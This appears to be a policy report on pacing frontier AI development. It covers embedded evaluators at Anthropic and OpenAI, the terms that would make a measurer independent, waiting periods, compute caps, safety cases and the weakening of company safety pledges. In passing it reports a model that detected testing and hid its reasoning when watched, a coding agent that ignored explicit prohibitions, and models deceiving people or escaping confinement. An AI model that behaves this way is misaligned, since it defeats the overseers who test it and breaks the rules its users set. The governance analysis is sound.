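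Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to companies. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. METR became an embedded partner in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, and says Anthropic wants them to understand its systems as well as it does.

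OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Assessor | What it may examine | Whom it may question | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Employees, who may share information as they would with a colleague | Its findings, with redactions in narrow categories |
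| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, and monitoring systems | Approved employees, and others if OpenAI is informed | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Approved researchers | Results for released models only, with redactions |

METR's position at Anthropic comes fairly close to the promise. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR's six staff there have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers, with SecureBio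 in the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand those rights after SecureBio's current review.

The heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's acceleration was a separate project that began before the embedding, so it doesn't show how the new terms will work. Excluding model architecture could matter for a threshold on AI-driven research, because a change in architecture is another possible explanation for faster progress.

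OpenAI's arrangements are further from the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six people over four months. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

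The scope of the assessments is as important as the assessors' access. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to consulting than to auditing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but observed that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, the first task on Amodei's list. None of the four assignments, as announced, includes deciding whether a model has crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds.

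In September, OpenAI itself had proposed something closer to that task. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases and ask whether staff had met the conditions in them. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is managing a risk adequately.

Responding to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a broader assessment for early 2027. A gradual start is reasonable for work this sensitive, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and these pilots do not provide it. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed along with two other safety employees, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for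 the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, so he knew the subject well, but he was in dispute with his former employer.

That investigation shows how limited time can affect a measurement. Its three researchers had two days on site, later extended to six, or at most 18 working days combined. METR, by comparison, spent about 140 working days studying Anthropic's acceleration. The investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

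### The case for limits, and the reply

The companies' main fear is that an outsider will leak something valuable. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious users, and that computing and training details are commercially sensitive. It gave similar reasons for redacting METR's November report. Before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to the Reuters report that NDTV carried.

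Some other limits are also reasonable. Customers have not agreed to let evaluators read their data. A description of a weak safeguard could help attackers, which is why OpenAI's principles allow time for repairs before publication. Informal remarks by employees can be mistaken, so Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects readers from rumour, but it makes an employee's account of a problem harder to use when OpenAI would rather not discuss it.

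Evaluators reply that they can keep a company's secrets without giving it control of the findings. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes using code names for unreleased models and developers, even in private conversation, and separate copies of its software that only the people on an evaluation can open. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on its work. It also asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

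Both Apollo and Transluce secured the right to explain how restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. These disclosures let readers discount findings that rest on little evidence, but they don't supply the missing evidence. A trade secret may be the best evidence of a risk, in which case neither side can give way completely.

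The most promising compromise is to let another body read the full findings in confidence. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access. That committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still belongs to the organisation under assessment. A regulator or second evaluator bound by the same secrecy would be a better choice, because it could confirm the result without being responsible for the company.

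### Terms that make a measurer independent

An agreement would need at least six terms to make a measurer independent in practice. Existing arrangements already contain pieces of most of them.

A regulator or a joint body should choose the assessor from a list of qualified organisations, by lot if several are suitable. The developer could object to a particular person because of a stated conflict of interest or security concern, but could not select the team. The field is small, so the appointing body will sometimes have to accept assessors with past ties to the developer and publish those ties. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines protocols that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could serve as a starting point.

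Developers can still pay for measurement, provided the money goes into a common fund and the amount does not depend on the finding. The fund should also cover computing and access to models, so that a measurer doesn't rely on free tokens from the company it tests. Measurers and their staff should hold no shares in any developer, since someone with shares in a rival could gain if a crossing is declared.

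The measurer should have access to whatever the developer's own staff use to judge whether the threshold has been met, including unreleased models, training records and private conversations with employees. The measurer should have at least 20 business days unless it agrees that it needs fewer. Any refusal of access should come with a written reason and a deadline for resolving it. If the missing material could change the result, the threshold should count as met until the developer supplies it.

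On a fixed date, the measurer should publish the reading, its margin of error, the baseline and whether the threshold is met, without asking permission. The developer may remove only details in categories the agreement lists, such as customer data and unfixed security flaws, and a second reader outside the company should see the complete version. If the threshold is a number, publishing the reading should itself count as the declaration. If it requires judgement, a panel with no stake in the outcome should vote by a set date, and the agreement should state which result applies if the panel cannot reach a majority.

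The measurer should serve a fixed term, and only the appointing body should be able to remove it, for reasons such as misconduct or a serious leak. The agreement should name a substitute in advance, with access already arranged, because a developer could otherwise avoid being measured by driving its measurer away.

Either side should be able to appeal within a short period, such as 15 days, to reviewers who had no part in the first decision. The public body that appointed the measurer should have the same right, so that someone can challenge a mistaken finding that the threshold has not been met. Reviewers would check the data, the calculation and the interpretation of the agreed terms, but could not change the threshold. A declared crossing should stand during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could delay the response by appealing.

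## What a crossing sets off, and whether the promise holds

Once someone declares a crossing, the developer is committed to carrying out the promised response, which can range from a short notice to a complete halt. The table ranks five responses by how burdensome they usually are for the developer.

| Response | How it starts | What someone must still judge | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
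| Disclosure | Automatically | Whether the account is complete | A state agency, through fines |
| Audit | Automatically | Whether the findings call for anything more | A regulator that appoints the auditor |
| Added safeguards | Automatically | Whether the safeguards are strong enough | A regulator, though today it is mostly the developer |
| Waiting period | Automatically, with a fixed end date | Which models and which work it covers | An agency or embedded evaluator that can see usage records |
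| Halt | Usually by decision | Whether to begin it and when to lift it | A government with the power to block a model, subject to the courts |

It makes sense to start light responses automatically because a false trigger wastes little, but they achieve little unless someone can act on what they reveal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports audited risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Anthropic has already written a separate framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own policy, and he reads the framework as written for the state and the policy as the one "for real".

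*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation that would use most of this range. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and outsiders would test it. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, supports giving the government that power. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that any process will involve contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

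When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on whether the rule requires proof of safety or proof of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to a new model because it could no longer make a good case that the model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, as Holden Karnofsky reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If the response had been to halt the model, a rule requiring proof of safety would have stopped it for all that time, while one requiring proof of danger would not have stopped it at all.

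### The waiting period

Under a waiting period, a developer may finish and test a model but may not use it straight away to build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it. Amodei proposes that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

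Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March. Under Anthropic's trial, its researchers could start using it to improve later models on 15 March. Under the proposed law, they would have to wait until a date between 30 April and 30 May. The difference also matters for testing, because a 14-day wait contains only ten business days, half of AEF-1's usual minimum for an outside assessment.

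Each wait costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can go on using the older model. If the wait is *w* days, then

delay from one wait = *w* × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

| Research speed with the new model, relative to the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
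| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A single wait delays progress by at most its own length, but the delays add up over successive AI models. They also grow if each model speeds up research more than the last. The AI Futures Project has a fuller model of this process, and Lifland gives its median results.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
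|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, not just to major new models. Lifland calls these assumptions generous, and the estimates are also very uncertain. Still, it is plausible that the rule would delay full automation by about one waiting period and the later milestone by up to twice that. Lifland welcomes both versions but wants a longer period.

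The trigger is the weak point. Amodei would apply the wait to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", but he doesn't say how much greater counts as significant, on which index, or compared with which model. Anthropic's trial covers any model that advances the frontier, which is also unclear. If that means the industry's frontier, a company slightly behind its rivals might never have to wait.

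The choice of comparison model matters most. Suppose a gain of five points on some capability index counts as significant, and each month a developer finishes a model that scores two points higher than the last. No model triggers a wait if each is compared with its predecessor, but the third does if the comparison is with the best model that has already been through a wait, because it is six points ahead.

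Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI has suggested for shared limits, would be a poor index here on its own. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from training after the prediction stage and from letting models reason before answering. Using perplexity alone to trigger a wait would have missed nearly all of that progress.

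A workable rule must also cover versions saved partway through training and models that other companies buy. Otherwise a developer could use a nearly finished copy, or a rival could use the released model while its maker waits. The clause below addresses both gaps.

> A model must wait if it scores at least five points higher than the comparison model on the index in the annex. The comparison model is the most capable model that has completed a wait. Until one has, it is the most capable model that was in use when this agreement began. The measurer determines the score, and a model without a valid score must wait. The wait lasts 75 days and starts when the measurer receives the finished model with full access for testing. It restarts if further training raises the score by more than one point. Until the wait ends, no frontier developer may use the model, a version saved during its training,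 or data from either to make a frontier model more capable. Work on security, monitoring and safety is exempt if the developer describes the project to the measurer beforehand and lets the measurer inspect the usage records. The measurer may extend the wait once, by up to 90 days, if it publishes its reasons. If the developer delays the measurer's tests, the wait lasts until they are complete.

The exemption is the part most open to gaming, since a method for making a model more reliable can also make it more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that in Anthropic's trial, the company itself decides how to separate the two. Its author, a programmer, compares the rule to written instructions for coding agents. One such agent twice did something its instructions forbade in capital letters. Usage records would at least let an outsider see which projects had used the model.

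### The training run that moved to January

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. He said the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of specialists to security work and was moving over 100 more, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

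Lifland estimates that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model's estimate is a little low. Research continues during the delay, and so does smaller-scale work that Amodei expects to make up part of the lost time. Amodei calls six weeks a large delay because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while the delay barely changes when anyone builds a dangerous model.

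No published threshold governs when this delay starts or ends. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day that training starts. The best outside evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, in which it told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that something was postponed. He also notes that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay affected future products more than current sales. But the company has held back the general release of some newer models.

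A developer that wants credit for a delay could file its training schedule with an outside evaluator beforehand. The evaluator could then confirm how long the delay lasted without publishing the schedule.

### Promises rewritten as they came due

Anthropic chose that delay freely. A promise made years earlier is a harder test, because keeping it may by then seem burdensome or pointless. In September 2023, the company described its AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous, and committed to defining level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force still did not fully define level 4.

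Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the level, and that these were missing. Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing the change, but its main list of revisions did not mention the dropped pledge. On this evidence, Anthropic let a specific promise lapse in a way that few readers would have noticed, but it did not rewrite the rule at the last moment, since the revision came seven months before the release.

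A much larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause unilaterally if it could not meet its own safety standards. Karnofsky, who had joined the company in January 2025, led the rewriting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gives several reasons:

- **Rivals.** He does not think it good for responsible developers to slow down alone while others continue. METR's original 2023 proposal had allowed for an exception in that case.
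- **Feasibility.** Most people read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to protect its next generation of models from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years.
- **Unclear evidence.** He expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Outsiders would probably see a unilateral pause during that time as a false alarm.
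- **Distorted assessment.** He felt that the old policy put pressure on the company's judgements of risk.

The last reason is an admission from inside a company that a burdensome response can bias the measurement, as happened with Libor. It supports outside measurement at least as strongly as it supports a lighter response.

In December 2024, well before this change, Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* compared if-then commitments to an early version of a product, released to find its faults. He suggested that critics look less at missing rigour and more at how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the open questions they list. He says the old policy got many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on making models harder to trick into helping with weapons, which he thinks would not have happened without a policy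 like it. He calls its effect on information security mixed, because the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from routine improvements.

Critics can accept all of this and still object that a draft cannot serve as a commitment. A rival, a regulator or a worried employee can rely on a promise only if the company will keep it even when it would prefer to break it. A safety researcher at a leading company told Obsolete in 2024 that voluntary arrangements work until systems approach human level and competition takes over.

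METR's proposal offered a middle course, an exception for developers that went ahead because of their rivals. A developer using it would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. The promise would have stayed in force, and the departure from it would have been public. Karnofsky now considers the wording too strong, because no one has evidence of danger as clear as it implies. But a softer version could still require the company to announce which standard it had failed to meet and which rival's conduct had led it to continue.

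*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes another check on gradual retreat, asking what triggers a cautious person would have written some years ago. A list from 2020 might have called for a pause if a model appeared to deceive people, broke out of confinement in a simple test, or acted with some independence. Models have since done all three or come close, and no general pause followed. This exercise helps people notice shifting standards, but it cannot replace a trigger fixed in advance, because whoever writes the list already knows what has happened. Some of those triggers would also have been poor, since useful software now routinely acts with some independence.

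OpenAI built its exception into the policy itself. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a 2025 revision under which the company might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Stating the exception in advance is more candid than dropping a promise later, but it lets the least careful competitor influence the standard. Still, OpenAI did not wait for others when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, a decision it says came "at a real competitive cost".

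A 2025 example from Google DeepMind concerned the company's practice more than its policy's wording. According to Obsolete, the company went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, and the first version was light on details. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework added the lower "tracked" levels, so not every revision weakens a policy.

### What makes a promise harder to rewrite

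Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to its policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account. Every person or body involved is part of the company or was set up by it, and Obsolete found no penalty for breaking the policy beyond damage to the company's reputation. An agreement could add several stronger obstacles to changing the policy.

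The simplest safeguard is a notice period. A developer would have to announce any weakening 180 days ahead, and the change would apply only to models whose training began after that. A company that saw a model approaching a threshold could no longer weaken the threshold for that model. Bad rules would also last longer, which is Karnofsky's main worry about rigid commitments. Letting developers strengthen rules immediately would remove part of that problem. Someone outside the company would have to decide which changes count as weakening, since Anthropic could describe its July 2026 change to the acceleration threshold as a clarification.

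A counterparty is someone who can refuse a change to a commitment or go to court over it. Argentina could not escape its GDP securities by redefining growth, because investors held a contract and sued. A company policy addressed to the public has no counterparty. Developers could sign their commitments with a public body or an insurer, which would have reason to enforce them. Customers would be a weaker choice because many want the next model as soon as possible.

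Putting money at stake deters rewriting better than it deters gaming, because everyone can see a published policy change. A deposit that the developer loses if it weakens the policy therefore needs only to exceed what the change is worth, though that could still be a very large sum. Anthropic's listing in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, so avoiding a 1 percent fall in its value would be worth $15 billion, and a deposit of $100 million would not affect the decision.

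Law is the strongest obstacle to abandoning a commitment, since a company cannot repeal it, but laws are slow to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November 2026 elections. An AI bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible. However, President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract enough votes for an override. The first federal triggers are therefore more likely to set off disclosure than a halt.

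Ordinary liability can supplement a weaker statute. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. He would also let states go further than federal law in most areas. A company that abandoned its own safety standard shortly before an accident might find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

A promise is easier to make and to escape when it depends on what rivals do. If a pledge binds only when five rivals all comply, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of complying, it binds about a third of the time (0.8^5). Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge of this kind, because at least one rival would always refuse. A narrower condition would help. It could specify which rival conduct matters, require an outsider to confirm it, and let the developer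 relax only the matching safeguard.

Someone also has to find out what rivals are doing, and OpenAI complains that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Agreements between competitors also raise legal problems. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support".

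American law cannot bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They learn from American models, copy efficient methods and sometimes steal secrets. If American companies held each model back for a further six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the gap might change little. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also expect a US slowdown to slow China. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' computing or research methods to reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

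Amodei's version of the waiting period restricts the use of a new model in research but not its sale, so Chinese developers could learn from a released model before its maker was allowed to use it in research. Delaying the release for the same period would remove most of that advantage, unless someone had stolen the model.

### Research compute caps or safety cases

Many people in the industry now say they want to pace AI development, or control how fast it proceeds. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that nobody agrees on what this involves or how to enforce it. The two main proposals differ in how much they fix in advance. One sets a numerical cap on the computing power a company may use to make models more capable. The other blocks a model that has reached a capability threshold unless its developer can make a convincing safety case for it.

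*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, sets out the cap on the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. They would then move computing from capabilities research to other uses. In an illustrative case, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the total, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and other research from 4 to 11 percent. Any customer computing that the company also trains on counts towards the capped share, which closes an obvious loophole.

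Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their term for runaway AI self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent a disaster, and would use it to negotiate something more durable. The cap has the great advantage of not depending on anyone recognising danger. An auditor can check what the chips were doing without having to work out whether a model is plotting against its developer.

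*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives theoretical support. It models the length of tasks AI can complete and finds that halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length. If task length had been doubling every four months, a tenfold increase would take about 27 months at the slower rate instead of 13. But the model assumes that better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments, so it rules out a rapid rise driven by software alone, which is one of the outcomes people most want to prevent.

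A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research also doesn't stop the amount from growing. If a company's total computing power tripled each year, cutting that share from 64 to 15 percent would reduce the computing power used for the research by a factor of about 4.3, but it would return to its earlier level after about 16 months. The permitted share would have to keep falling to keep slowing progress. Better algorithms would shorten the time further. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*.

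The cap's other weakness is that it depends on how a company classifies its work. If a company at the 15 percent limit used another 5 percent of its computing for capabilities work but labelled it safety research, it would exceed the limit by a third. The waiting period has the same problem, but there work needs only a plausible description to be exempt, whereas an auditor of computing can also compare each project's code and results with its label.

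The argument for safety cases is that they address the danger directly. A cap slows harmless and harmful research alike, and a model built within the cap could still be dangerous. A developer that must prove its safeguards work before proceeding also has a strong reason to build them, and Karnofsky's account of the work on resisting misuse suggests that such pressure can succeed. OpenAI favours such requirements and would start by requiring proof that people can monitor the models. It wants the standards to allow for different technical approaches and accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

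Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, replies that such a system may act too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. Blocking a dangerous model also doesn't prevent theft of the research behind it. His deeper objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy commercial pressure, and companies could continue much as before with official approval.

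Astra's release partly supports that worry. Rodriguez reports that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. By her account, testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. A binding system might have led to a different result because auditors could have refused the release, but they would have had no better evidence to base that decision on.

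The two approaches can work together. Lifland wants a government power to block dangerous models as well as a cap. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a sequence that fits a pre-specified trigger well. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would first set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI crossed one, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing models. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they would build the means of measurement now and hold off on the response until AI crossed a threshold.

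Better evidence could settle much of the dispute. The main unknown about the cap is how strongly progress depends on computing power. The recent pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic could partly test this if the companies disclose how much computing power each kind of research used before, during and after the pauses. If capabilities kept improving at nearly the same rate on much less computing power, a cap would do little to delay progress. Two auditors could also classify the same company's records separately, and wide disagreement between them would mean that the 15 percent limit is much less exact than it looks.

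The people who judge safety cases need to be tested. Researchers could give independent assessors a set of small models, half of them with a hidden dangerous behaviour, and ask for a verdict on a safety case for each. This would measure the assessors' miss rate and false-alarm rate, which no existing review of a frontier model can do. Catching most of the flawed models would weaken Westover's objection, though a frontier model might hide its behaviour better than a small one. If the assessors passed half of the flawed models, their approval would be a poor reason to let a developer proceed.
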